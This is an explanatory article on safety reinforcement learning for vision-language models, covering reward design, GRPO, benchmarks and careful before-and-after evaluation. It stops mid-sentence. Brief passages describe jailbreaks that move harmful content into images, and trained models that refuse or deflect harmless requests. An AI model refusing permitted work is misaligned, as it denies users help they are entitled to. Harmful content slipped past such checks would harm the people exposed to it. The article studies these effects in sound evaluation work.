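# General visual reasoning after safety reinforcement learning of vision-language models

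## What safety reinforcement learning changes in a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text and replies in text. People use them to read charts, solve geometry problems from diagrams and answer questions about photographs. Developers also train them to decline harmful requests. Images make this harder, because someone can put the harmful part of a request in the image and type a question that looks innocent.

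Safety reinforcement learning (safety RL) is one form of this training. The model writes several answers to a request, a scoring procedure rates each answer for safety, and an update to the model's weights makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Developers want the update to change when the model refuses. It may also change how well the model reads a chart, which the scoring procedure often cannot detect.

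### From image to answer

Most current VLMs have the three parts that *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes for Qwen3-VL, an open model family that several safety experiments use as their starting point. A vision encoder converts the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing a small region. A connector then converts these vectors into "visual tokens", which are vectors as wide as the language model's word vectors. In Qwen3-VL, the connector is a small two-layer network that compresses each 2 × 2 block of feature vectors into one visual token. The language model processes visual and word tokens together and produces its reply one token at a time. Qwen3-VL also passes features from several encoder layers directly into matching layers of the language model to preserve visual detail.

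The language model receives visual tokens, not pixels. A misreading of a chart can therefore start in the encoder, in the connecting layer, or in the language model itself, even when the visual tokens are good.

Many recent VLMs write out their reasoning before the answer, and that reasoning affects what follows. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) sets out the standard formalism, in which the state consists of the image, the prompt and all the tokens so far, and the action is the choice of the next token. Once the model has written "the bar reaches 40", that claim is part of the state, and every later token depends on it. Safety training can also shape the reasoning. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the model caption the image, label the image, the text and their combination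 as safe or unsafe, summarize the risk, and only then answer or decline.

### One image, two requests

Suppose two users give a model the same photograph of household cleaning products. One asks how to combine them to make a poisonous gas, and the other asks which is suitable for a marble worktop. A reward for safety alone would be highest for a model that declined both questions. A joint harmlessness-helpfulness reward gives a high score for declining the gas question and for answering the marble question well.

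Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, writes such a reward out in full. A separate scoring model estimates three probabilities: $p_h$, that the answer gives real help with a harmful request; $p_r$, that the answer declines or deflects; and $p_f$, that it usefully addresses the request. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - p_h & \text{for a harmful prompt,} \\ 0.65\,p_f + 0.35\,(1 - p_r) & \text{for a harmless prompt.} \end{cases}$$

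If the model declines the gas question and the scorer sets $p_h$ at 0.02, the reward is 0.98. Recipe-style instructions with $p_h = 0.9$ get 0.1. On the marble question, a useful answer with $p_f = 0.9$ and $p_r = 0.05$ gets about 0.92, while a refusal with $p_f = 0.05$ and $p_r = 0.9$ gets about 0.07. Han uses labels set in advance in the training data, not the scorer, to determine which prompts count as harmful. Such scorers flag too many harmless requests, so a reward based on their classifications would push the model towards refusing everything.

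One variant of *InvThink* (2025), a method for text-only models, computes its reward from a safety score and subtracts 0.3 whenever the model declines a prompt that the safety judge considers safe. Rong and colleagues use fixed rules instead. Half of their reward depends on whether the safety labels in the reasoning are correct, and half on whether the model declined or responded as it should have. An answer in the wrong format gets no reward.

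Suppose the model tells the second user to pick "the pH-neutral stone cleaner on the left", but no such bottle is on the shelf. Han's scorer receives the request and the answer but not the image, so it would treat this as a useful reply. The rules of Rong and colleagues would also miss the mistake, because they detect refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and "cannot", which this reply does not contain. *SafeCap* (2026), which rewards a model for captions that support a sound safety decision, acknowledges the same gap. The language model that checks the captions does not receive the image, so the reward alone cannot reveal factual errors in them.

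Han uses a human audit to defend scoring answers from their text alone. An annotator who saw the images agreed more closely with a text-only judge than with an image-reading one (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.85 against 0.71). This is decent evidence that harm shows in the text of an answer. The annotator did not label the answers' factual accuracy about the image.

### How GRPO turns scores into an update

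Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model in mathematics. Older methods train a second large network to predict the expected reward. GRPO instead compares a model's answers to the same prompt with one another.

1. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt. Han uses four, Rong and colleagues eight, and *DeepSeekMath* 64.
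2. The scoring procedure gives each answer a reward $r_i$.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. The update raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one. A clipping rule limits the step: once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, the objective offers nothing for moving it further.
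5. A KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) adds a cost for moving the model's outputs away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before training.

For a single token, *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence as $\rho - \log \rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. A token whose probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.5 has $\rho = 0.5$ and an estimate of about 0.19. The penalty is this estimate multiplied by a coefficient, which is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.02 for Han and 0.01 for Rong and colleagues. The penalty is optional, and the main runs of *SafeCap* omit it. It holds outputs close to the old model's, which may also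 protect old abilities.

If the model answers the gas question four times, it might refuse twice, for a reward of 1 each time, and explain the mixture twice, for a reward of 0 each time. The mean reward is 0.5, and every reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1 for each refusal and −1 for each explanation. (Some software divides by $G - 1$ when it computes the standard deviation, which gives ±0.87.) The update makes the two refusals more likely and the two explanations less likely.

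If the model declines in all four answers, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if it explains the mixture in all four. When the rewards are equal, only the KL penalty, if there is one, affects training on that prompt, however good or bad the answers are. The choice of prompts therefore matters a great deal. Han started with 598 candidate harmful prompts, found 130 for which the untrained model's four answers included both harmful and harmless ones, and trained on 120 of those.

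Dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to prompts that a model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, for example, the one success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The division also removes the size of the gap between answers. Four refusals with scores of 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97 again get +1, +1, −1 and −1, so a difference of 0.01 has as much effect as a large one. For the same reason, doubling the penalty for harm changes nothing within a group of answers to a harmful prompt, since the factor cancels.

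### Why other abilities are at stake

A VLM has no separate safety module for this training to adjust. Han trains small add-on matrices attached to all the model's linear layers, which process requests about bar charts as well as requests about poison gas. Making the model more likely to refuse one kind of prompt can therefore change its answers to another.

In the basic form of GRPO, the update also treats all parts of an answer alike, because every token gets the advantage of the whole answer. *InvThink* computes the reward from the final response alone but applies the update to everything the model wrote, including its reasoning. If a refusal to the gas question earns +1 but opens by describing two bottles on a shelf that holds five, the update reinforces the miscount as much as the refusal. Perhaps such errors appear equally often in good and bad answers and cancel out over thousands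 of prompts, but the reward does not ensure this.

A developer can add a capability reward, which is a reward for solving general tasks. *COSMO-RL* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines safety scoring with a check on whether the answer mentions the key visual elements. For knowledge questions, it also uses a verifier that scores correctness and confidence. (Its optimizer, CPGD, is a relative of GRPO that also clips its updates and penalizes drift.) A capability reward like this penalizes the model for misreading the image, which a reward for safety and helpfulness alone may not do.

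### Alignment tax and reasoning tax

The loss of general ability through alignment training is called the alignment tax, or the safety tax when the training is for safety. Ding and colleagues take the term "safety tax" from earlier work on large reasoning models. They use it for cases where fine-tuning a reasoning model on worked examples of safe reasoning restores its safety but makes it reason less well or decline harmless questions. These two outcomes are worth distinguishing because a model that refuses a geometry problem scores zero on it but may still be able to solve it.

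The reasoning tax is the opposite effect, in which training for reasoning makes the model less safe. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed the term in *SafeMLRM* after comparing five multimodal reasoning models with the four base models from which other teams had built them. They gave each model harmful requests on ten topics, both as plain text and as jailbreaks that move the harmful content into an image. Another language model rated each reply for harm from 0 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as a successful attack.

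The paper's main reported result is that attack success rates were "37.44%" higher in the reasoning models than in the base models, which almost certainly means percentage points. The detailed results give rates of 59.52% and 28.22% and call the difference "31.30% higher", although the relative increase is more than 100%. The abstract also reports an average 3.4-fold increase, which would be inconsistent with a relative rise of 37%. But the paper never derives the 37.44 figure, and no pair of rates in it yields that number, so the 31.30-point difference is safer to cite.

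The abstract links its headline result to adversarial attacks, but the harm ratings change more on plain requests. On one of the two test sets, the average rating for plain requests over the ten topics rises from 1.5 for the base model Qwen2.5-VL to 3.6 for R1-Onevision, the reasoning model derived from it. Under jailbreaks, the average rises only from 3.6 to 4.2, because the base model was already weak against them and its ratings had less room to worsen. By contrast, Fang and colleagues report that Mulberry-Llama, one of the five reasoning models, has a success rate 4.8 points lower than its base model's. Their tables show that its safety improves on plain requests but worsens under jailbreaks.

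The reasoning tax looks real in most of these models, though its size is uncertain. The comparison cannot show how much of it is due to reinforcement learning, because developers trained the five models with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. Fang and colleagues measured safety after training for reasoning, so their results are not evidence of an alignment tax, which would be a loss of reasoning ability after safety training.

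### The claims in dispute

Published work on safety RL for VLMs supports, or at least suggests, three different expectations about general ability.

- **Safety RL costs nothing.** Rong and colleagues say that their method improves safety "without sacrificing general capabilities". On this view the update changes the decision to answer or decline and leaves the rest of the model roughly where it was.
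- **General ability improves, because safety and visual problem-solving share the same reasoning.** A model that must work out what an image and a question mean together gets practice that could carry over to diagrams. Rong and colleagues credit better reasoning for the gains they report. Ding and colleagues argue for the link in the other direction too: a model that reasons well is better placed to foresee harm.
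- **Perception or visual mathematics gets worse.** This is what one would fear from a reward that never checks the image, and an average over many tests could hide it. Even Ding and colleagues, who report gains overall, still see tension between safety and some general abilities, especially instruction following.

After safety reinforcement learning, a single model might perform as well as before on everyday questions about photographs, improve on multi-step diagram problems, and get worse at counting the bottles on a shelf.

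## Choosing tests of general visual ability

"General ability" is several abilities, and safety training can move them in opposite directions. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-ToolKit*, compared a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with a version that had learned from VLGuard, a collection of safety examples. Accuracy on POPE, a test of whether the model sees which objects are in a photograph, rose from 82.57% to 87.77%. On MM-Vet, which asks for free-form answers about images, the score fell from 62.2 to 39.4. MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, moved by half a point. The average over five tests fell by 4 points, which describes none of these results, and a developer who had run only POPE would have reported an improvement. (Learning from VLGuard is supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, but the measurement problem is the same.)

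### What each test measures

Eight common image tests and two text-only ones differ in what they ask and in what a lower score would suggest.

| Test | Typical question | Size | Scoring | What a fall would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Is there a fork in the image? | 9,000 questions on 500 photographs | Yes/no accuracy or F1 | More invented or missed objects, or a drift towards one answer |
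| IconQA | How many of the shapes are circles? | About 107,000 | Accuracy; multiple choice and fill-in | Worse counting, comparing or matching in simple drawings |
| ScienceQA | Which of these two pictured magnets pulls harder? | About 21,000, roughly half with an image | Multiple-choice accuracy | Weaker school science or diagram reading |
| MathVista | What is the angle at B in this figure? | 6,141; usually a 1,000-question subset | Accuracy of the final answer | Misread figures or faulty calculation |
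| MMMU | Which diagnosis fits this scan? | About 11,500; usually a 900-question subset | Accuracy, mostly multiple choice | Lost knowledge, reasoning or perception |
| OlympiadBench | A competition problem in mathematics or physics | About 8,500, some without an image | Equivalence to the reference answer; proofs need a human | Long chains of reasoning that break down |
| GAOKAO-MM | A question from China's university entrance examination | 650 questions, 897 images | Match with the answer key | Weaker examination knowledge, or weaker Chinese |
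| MM-Vet | What is funny about this picture? | 218 questions on 200 images | A language model gives 0 to 1 against a reference | Less accurate, less complete or more evasive answers |
| GPQA Diamond | A graduate-level science question | 198, no images | Multiple-choice accuracy | Lost knowledge or reasoning |
| IFEval | Answer in more than 400 words, without commas | About 540, no images | A program checks each instruction | Worse instruction following |

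POPE's questions come in three sets of 3,000, and the correct answer is "yes" half the time. The other half ask about absent objects, which are chosen at random in the first set, from the most common objects in the second, and from objects that usually appear alongside what the photograph shows in the third. A model that expects a fork wherever it sees a plate will do badly on the third set. Guessing earns 50%, so a fall from 83% to 73% removes almost a third of the model's margin over guessing. Recording how often the model answers "yes" is also useful, because a model that has only become more inclined to say "no" loses accuracy too.

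IconQA requires little knowledge, since its drawings and questions suit young schoolchildren, so a lower score after safety training is fairly direct evidence that the model has become worse at seeing or counting. ScienceQA is harder to interpret because about half its questions have no image, and a good score on those can hide a decline on the rest. Evaluations should therefore report the score on the questions with images.

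A lower MathVista score could come from worse perception or worse calculation. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) traces the questions to 28 older datasets and three new ones, and they include charts, tables and geometry diagrams that the model has to read before it can calculate. The score also depends heavily on how much the model reasons. In *MMGist*, an audit of 18 image benchmarks, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) ran five commercial models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Between low and high, the average on science and mathematics questions rose from 38.9 to 49.1, while the average on visual perception rose only from 59.2 to 60.7. So if safety training makes a model reason more briefly, its MathVista score could drop even if its perception is unchanged.

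MMMU, OlympiadBench and GAOKAO-MM test even more abilities at once, so a lower score on any one of them does not by itself show which part of the model has got worse. MMMU covers six broad fields, from art to engineering, at college level. OlympiadBench covers fewer fields but requires longer derivations. GAOKAO-MM is in Chinese, so a drop that does not appear on English tests may reflect weaker language ability rather than weaker vision.

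MM-Vet is the closest of these tests to ordinary use. Because answers are free-form and can earn partial credit, its scores are sensitive to habits that safety training is likely to change, such as hedging, declining to answer and leaving out detail. A multiple-choice test may barely detect these changes. However, MM-Vet has so few questions that each is worth nearly half a point out of 100.

GPQA Diamond and IFEval need no image, but they are useful for detecting losses in other abilities. IFEval, for instance, can pick up the strain on instruction following that Ding and colleagues reported. But stable scores on both are no evidence that a model has kept its visual ability, and neither score should count towards an average presented as a measure of it.

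### The blind control

A model may be able to answer a visual question without the image. A blind control tests for this by giving the model only the question and answer options. The evaluator then compares its accuracy with its accuracy when the image is included.

Yuan and colleagues gave five models from different providers only the text of each question, with eight attempts per question. Average accuracy was 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, a test of school science diagrams. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar MMMU result for a different model, GPT-4o, which answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. Guessing among four options would give about 25%.

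Yuan and colleagues attribute these results to questions whose wording leaves only one plausible option and to questions that really test a fact the language model has already learned. A model whose vision has deteriorated can therefore maintain its performance on about half of MMMU.

Comparing a model before and after safety training with the blind control takes four runs, because both versions must be tested with and without images. Suppose the base model scores 51% with images and 40% without, and the trained model scores 51% with images and 45% without. The score with images is unchanged, but images add 11 points for the base model and only 6 for the trained model. The trained model uses the images less effectively and makes up for it by guessing better from the text.

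The gap between scores with and without the image can also widen without any improvement in vision. A safety-trained model may more readily say that it cannot answer without seeing the image, which lowers its blind score. Refusals in the blind runs should therefore be counted separately.

A test with a low blind score before training may still have shortcuts that a model can learn. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a blind language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text of part of a test and measured it on the rest. This raised the blind score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, which both generate their questions from templates. On MMMU the blind model learned little, because success there depends on knowledge, not on patterns in the questions. Learned shortcuts matter most when a developer adds a capability reward, because a gain may come from the templates if the training questions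 share them with the test.

Some tests have the control built in. According to *A Model-Internal Protocol for Assessing Multimodal Models as Integrated Systems* (2026), MMStar leaves out questions that a model can reliably answer without the image. Its 1,500 multiple-choice questions cover areas such as fine detail, spatial relations and scenes with several objects.

### Tests that current models have nearly exhausted

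Yuan and colleagues also gave all 23,250 questions from their 18 benchmarks to 12 models, from lightweight to flagship. Average accuracy exceeded 90% on 49.7% of the questions. They then built a smaller benchmark, also called MMGist, by removing questions that models could answer blind (without the image), questions that nearly every model solved, and questions with defects such as a wrong answer key. Only 15.7% of the MMMU questions survived. CountBench, which asks how many objects a picture contains, lost 74.1% of the questions that had passed the blind filter, because the models found them too easy.

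POPE scores are also near the ceiling. Xu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model reached 90.13% after some of their training. ScienceQA's questions are school-level, so strong models are unlikely to have much more room to improve there.

Whether a test is saturated depends on the model, though. Most published safety experiments use small models. One such model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scores only 44.89% on MMMU and 54.3% on MathVista, so both scores have plenty of room to rise or fall.

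A retention test needs questions that the base model already gets right, since those are the only ones it can lose, whereas a leaderboard needs questions that separate strong models from weak ones. Very easy questions detect losses poorly, because a model can get noticeably worse and still answer them. Very hard questions are useless, because the base model has almost nothing to lose on them. For example, Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, scores 11.7 on the visual logic part of MMGist. A test on which the base model scores between 40% and 80% is probably best.

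Several tests from 2025 and 2026 can replace the older ones for stronger models:

- MMGist has 7,262 questions in seven groups, including expert knowledge, visual logic, diagrams and spatial understanding. The best of 27 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averages 66.8%. It reuses questions from MMMU, MathVista and others, so a developer who already runs those can filter the existing results.
- *KMMMU* (2026) is an expert-level test in Korean. Without images, Gemini-3-Flash falls from 45.15% to 20.43% and GPT-5-Mini from 21.32% to 9.75%. It is a much stricter test of vision than MMMU, but only for models with good Korean.
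- *MM-CoT* (2025) tests whether a chain of reasoning fits what an image or video shows. Its designers wrote wrong options that sound plausible, and accuracy drops sharply when they remove the visual input.
- VSI-Bench-Debiased is the version of VSI-Bench that Brown and colleagues repaired. A fine-tuned model's blind score on it is 32.0, down from 44.7 on the original.

*VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese test, shows that recent tests can have much the same weakness as MMMU. Without the visual evidence, commercial models average 51.47% and Gemini-3-Pro reaches 64.01%, compared with 25.92% for guessing.

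### Why helpfulness on safety prompts is not general ability

Many safety papers report a helpfulness score next to the safety score, but a rise in helpfulness doesn't prove that the model has kept its abilities. SaFeR-VLM, a training method from October 2025, illustrates why.

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SaFeR-VLM*, trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO. They started with about 159,000 examples from three alignment datasets, had seven VLMs answer each one three times, and kept about 10,000 for which the answers were of middling quality and varied a lot.

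1. The model writes five responses, each with a reasoning part and an answer.
2. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model labels each response safe or unsafe and scores it.
3. If a response is unsafe, or its reasoning scores 3 or less out of 10, the model writes an explanation of what was wrong with it. This is the reflection step. With that explanation in view, the model writes a new response.
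4. The reward model scores the new response. The update then applies to the explanation and the new response, in place of the original.

The reward is the sum of a reasoning score, an answer score and a small term for correct format. Safety awareness makes up 40% of the reasoning score, and use of evidence, including the image, makes up 25%. In the answer score, correctness and usefulness count for 30% each, completeness for 25% and safety for 15%. A response loses 2 to 4 points if it doesn't refer properly to the image where it should, and an invented fact limits both scores to 4 out of 10. Dangerous guidance without specific precautions gets the minimum.

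This reward is more carefully designed than those of Han and of Rong and colleagues, because the reward model receives the image and instructions to check the response against it. The reflection step also seems to help, since adding it in an ablation on the 3B model raised safety from 63.83 to 70.15 and helpfulness from 75.16 to 78.97.

Yi and colleagues evaluated the models with a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, which rates the reasoning and the answer separately, from 0 to 3 for helpfulness and from −3 to 3 for safety. Their helpfulness score is the percentage of reasoning and answers rated 2 or 3 for helpfulness. It rose from 48.25 to 78.97 for the 3B model and from 73.29 to 84.45 for the 7B model.

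Those gains are large, but all six test sets are safety benchmarks. The judge rates helpfulness by relevance, detail, clarity and structure, without a reference answer. The top safety rating goes to an "ideal refusal" that explains the risks and offers safe alternatives. On one of the six sets, BeaverTails-V, 95.57% of the 7B model's parts counted as helpful and 93.36% got the top safety rating, so at least 88.9% must have got both. Much of the measured helpfulness therefore seems to be the quality of the model's refusals and redirections. That quality is valuable, but these benchmarks don't test whether the model can find an angle in a diagram.

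The paper's main tables and appendix contain no general benchmark. Its second version is dated 9 October 2025, one day after the first, and was still the latest in January 2026.

Xu and colleagues later ran the missing tests, using SaFeR-VLM as a baseline for their own method.

| Test | 3B base | 3B SaFeR-VLM | 7B base | 7B SaFeR-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 82.57 | 73.23 | 85.17 | 79.87 |
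| MMStar | 49.4 | 44.13 | 60.6 | 58.87 |
| MathVista | 54.3 | 52.6 | 67.6 | 63.9 |
| MMMU | 44.89 | 35.0 | 51.11 | 51.33 |
| MM-Vet | 62.2 | 41.1 | 67.5 | 51.3 |
| Average | 58.67 | 49.21 | 66.39 | 61.05 |

The average score fell by 9.46 points for the 3B model and 5.34 for the 7B model. The 7B model's score did not fall on MMMU but fell by 16 points on MM-Vet, so the conclusion about that model would have depended on which test was used. Scores on POPE fell even though the reward was supposed to punish invented facts. Perhaps a 7-billion-parameter reward model misses too many of them, or checking images on safety prompts doesn't carry over to ordinary photographs.

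Even the gain in helpfulness depends on how it is measured. Yi and colleagues found that the 3B model's helpfulness on BeaverTails-V rose from 58.39 to 85.25. Xu and colleagues found that it fell from 65.76 to 53.22 when they used GPT-5-mini as the judge, rated only the final answer for helpfulness, and counted only the top rating.

The new scores call for some caution. Xu and colleagues were presenting a competing method, which looks better when the baseline does badly. On the other hand, Huahui Yi, the first author of *SaFeR-VLM*, is also an author of *SaFeR-ToolKit*, so the test is unlikely to be hostile or based on a misunderstanding of the method. We also can't tell from the scores how much of the MM-Vet loss comes from refusals or from answers in a format that the scorer handled badly. Still, they are the best evidence available on SaFeR-VLM's general ability, and they suggest a substantial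 loss.

### A minimal test set

Six tests cover the main abilities at a tolerable price. For a 3B to 8B model, a reasonable set is:

1. POPE, the 3,000 questions about objects that usually appear together. They are the most likely to catch a model that answers from expectation, and they need almost no knowledge or reasoning.
2. MMStar, because its questions depend on the image and cover more of perception than the presence of objects.
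3. The 1,000-question subset of MathVista, with a blind run, for multi-step reasoning from charts, tables and geometry.
4. The 900-question subset of MMMU, with a blind run, for expert knowledge. Nearly every other paper reports it, which makes comparison easy, but without the blind run it is weak evidence about vision.
5. MM-Vet, because it is the only one of the six that grades free-form answers about images, and the largest losses in the tests by Xu and colleagues were there. A developer should read the answers as well as the score, which is practical with 218 of them.
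6. IFEval, as a text-only check on instruction following. Its score belongs in a separate column.

This comes to roughly 9,000 answers per model, including the blind runs. If the base model already scores above 80% on MMMU or MathVista, the corresponding parts of MMGist are a better choice. Developers should add IconQA if their users work mainly with diagrams, and GAOKAO-MM if their users write in Chinese.

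## Comparing the model before and after training

A developer runs the base model and the safety-trained model on the chosen tests and compares their scores. The difference measures the effect of the training only if nothing else has changed. A reworded prompt or a different parser (the program that finds the final answer in the model's text) can change a score by more than the two or three points that usually separate the models.

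### Running both models

1. Fix the base model, which should be the exact checkpoint from which the safety training started. If supervised fine-tuning came before reinforcement learning, test the model after each stage to see which one caused a loss.
2. Fix the prompt word for word, including the system message and any instruction about answer format.
3. Fix the image resolution. In a model such as Qwen3-VL, halving an image's width and height leaves about a quarter as many visual tokens, and small chart labels may become illegible.
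4. Fix the sampling settings. These are the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and top-p, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens.
5. Fix the length limit, and set it high enough that hardly any answer from either model reaches it.
6. Run both models on the same items with the same hardware and software, and save every output in full.
7. Repeat with several seeds, the numbers that start the random number generator.
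8. Compare the base model's score with the one its developer published. If it is several points lower, find out why before looking at the trained model.

The choice of prompt can determine whether training appears to raise or lower a model's score. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions with checkable answers. On MathVista, averaged over three seeds, the trained model scored 70.1 and the base model 68.4 with the training prompt. With reworded instructions that meant the same thing, they scored 65.7 and 69.6. The same training therefore appears to add 1.7 points with one prompt and subtract 3.9 with the other. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tried 61 types of prompt on ten multimodal models and found that accuracy could shift by up to 15% with the phrasing. A developer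 should therefore also test both models with at least one prompt that does not resemble the training prompt.

Sampling settings and hardware can also change measured accuracy, at least on small tests. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested text-only models on mathematics problems. Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. Running the same model on a different computing cluster moved it by up to 8 points on AIME'24, which has only 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation between seeds was mostly about a point or less. They used three seeds for larger tests but recommend at least ten for tests as small as AIME'24. They also recommend tuning the temperature separately for each model. Identical settings are easier to defend in a retention test,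 but a second comparison with each model at its best temperature is a useful check.

Test scores depend on both the evaluation seed, which affects a finished model's answers, and the training seed, which affects the model itself, and varying one is no substitute for varying the other. In *LongR* (2026), a single text model scored from 35.79 to 37.77 on a long-document test across three evaluation seeds. In *PRIOR* (2026), three GRPO runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in the training seed had a standard deviation of 1.05 points on MathVista and 3.36 on CharXiv, a chart-reading test. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) reports scores of 47.3, 47.9 and 49.1 on a physics test for three training runs of Qwen3-VL-8B. A two-point drop after one training run could therefore be due to chance variation in training, and evaluating the resulting model more times would not rule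 that out.

Comparing the base model's score with published scores guards against a badly run baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most reported much lower scores for the base model than its developer or a standardized evaluation did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly evaluated base model. But published scores can't replace running the base model, because their prompts and settings may differ. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), a paper on reasoning in VLMs, combines leaderboard scores, scores from other papers and its own reruns in one comparison, which may be adequate for a rough ranking but not for measuring a two-point change.

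### Four kinds of lost item

A lost item is a question that the base model got right and the trained model did not. Evaluation code usually gives zero to anything except a readable, correct answer. The VLM benchmark *VISTA-Bench* (2026), for example, counts refusals and outputs with no identifiable answer as incorrect. *StemBind* (2026), another VLM benchmark, does the same when an answer names several option letters. The score alone therefore can't explain a loss, and the developer has to sort the lost items into four kinds, preferably in this order:

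1. Answers cut off by the length limit. The output has reached the maximum number of tokens without the marker that ends a reply. Check for these first, because most of them also lack a readable answer. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports the cut-off rate separately from the rate of unreadable answers, which is good practice.
2. Refusals. The model declines or deflects instead of attempting the question. A keyword search misses polite deflections and wrongly catches sentences such as "the ladder cannot reach the window". It is better to have a language model classify the outputs and a person check a sample.
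3. Answers that the parser could not read. The output is complete and attempts the question, but the parser finds no answer or picks out the wrong letter. A more tolerant parser or a human reader can recover the answer. Since a wrongly extracted letter looks just like a mistake by the model, someone should also read a sample of the apparent wrong answers.
4. Wrong answers. The output is complete and readable, and its answer does not match the key.

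Of the four kinds of failure, only wrong answers are evidence that the model has lost reasoning ability. A refusal leaves the ability untested, an unreadable output may contain the right answer, and a cut-off output might have reached it if the model had continued. All four still affect users, so a developer should also report refusals, unreadable outputs and cut-off outputs, but separately, because they have different remedies.

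Some unreadable answers reflect a model failure. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) describes a hand check of 500 text-only responses in which the parser failed on 1.3%. In 47% of the failures the model had given contradictory answers, and in 22% the output was pathological, such as one character repeated endlessly. The paper excludes unreadable answers from its accuracy figures, whereas *VISTA-Bench* counts them as wrong. Excluding them is risky in a before-and-after comparison, because a model would score higher if it produced gibberish on hard questions.

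Some wrong answers are also due to chance. On a question with four options, the base model may have guessed correctly and the trained model incorrectly. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) gives an example in which accuracy on such questions falls from 80% to 70%, and correcting for guessing reduces the raw loss of 10% to about 6%. Some answers change even without training. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran a text model at temperature zero, either with the same command or with changes to software and hardware that should make no difference. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the items switched between right and wrong. Running the base model twice measures this background rate with little extra compute.

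### How a handicapped base model makes training look good

If the parser can't extract many of the base model's answers, and training happens to teach the model the format the parser accepts, the score will rise even if the answers are no better.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this effect in text-only models that other teams had trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. One multiple-choice question from a science test asks for a runner's average speed. The base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model puts the letter B in a LaTeX answer box. Both are right, but a parser that reads only the box gives the base model zero. Lyu compared four parsers on the same saved outputs for 500 questions from that test. With the box-only parser, measured accuracy rises by 30.6 points after training. With Lyu's own parser, which reads an answer stated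 in a sentence or in the box, it rises by 9.8 points. With two other public parsers, it rises by 1.0 point and falls by 1.8 points.

Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the average gain shrank from 22.5 points to 4.0 under Lyu's parser, so 82% of the gain came from answer formatting. An independent check, in which language models read a sample of the responses, gave a share of 77%. For a 32-billion-parameter pair, the share was only 2%, because the base model already used the box when asked. Lyu tested no VLMs, but the mechanism does not require text-only input. It probably affected the VLM baseline scores that Rong and colleagues report for SafeGRPO.

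Small models seem especially prone to giving unreadable answers. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter text model cut the share of unreadable answers on Bangla law examinations from 26.1% to 0.2%. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists parser failure rates on one multiple-choice test, from 0% for several models to 97.6% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

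A tight length limit has the same effect. If the limit cuts off 15% of the base model's answers but only 3% of the trained model's, because training made them shorter, the score can rise by up to 12 points without the model solving anything new. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced accuracy, especially on problems that need long solutions. In *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models*, Ma, Chern and colleagues (2025) found that the length of a VLM's responses during reinforcement learning depends on the random seed, so the same limit may affect two runs of the same training differently.

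When a paper claims that a model kept its general visual reasoning, the greater danger is that improved answer formatting hides a real loss. If the trained model solves 4% fewer problems but the parser can read 4% more of its correct answers, the score barely changes. Lyu suggests naming the parser, reporting what share of the base model's answers it can read, and rescoring the saved outputs with a second parser, which requires no new training or model runs. Someone still has to read a sample of the outputs, because the second parser can fail too. In a pilot on a Llama model, the score from Lyu's second parser fell 19 points because training had moved the answers to places the parser didn't search.

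### Paired comparison

Because both models answer the same items, a developer can compare them item by item. Let $L$ be the number of items lost, $G$ the number gained (wrong before, right after) and $n$ the total. The change in accuracy is $(G - L)/n$. Its standard error, as *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives it for models before and after fine-tuning, is

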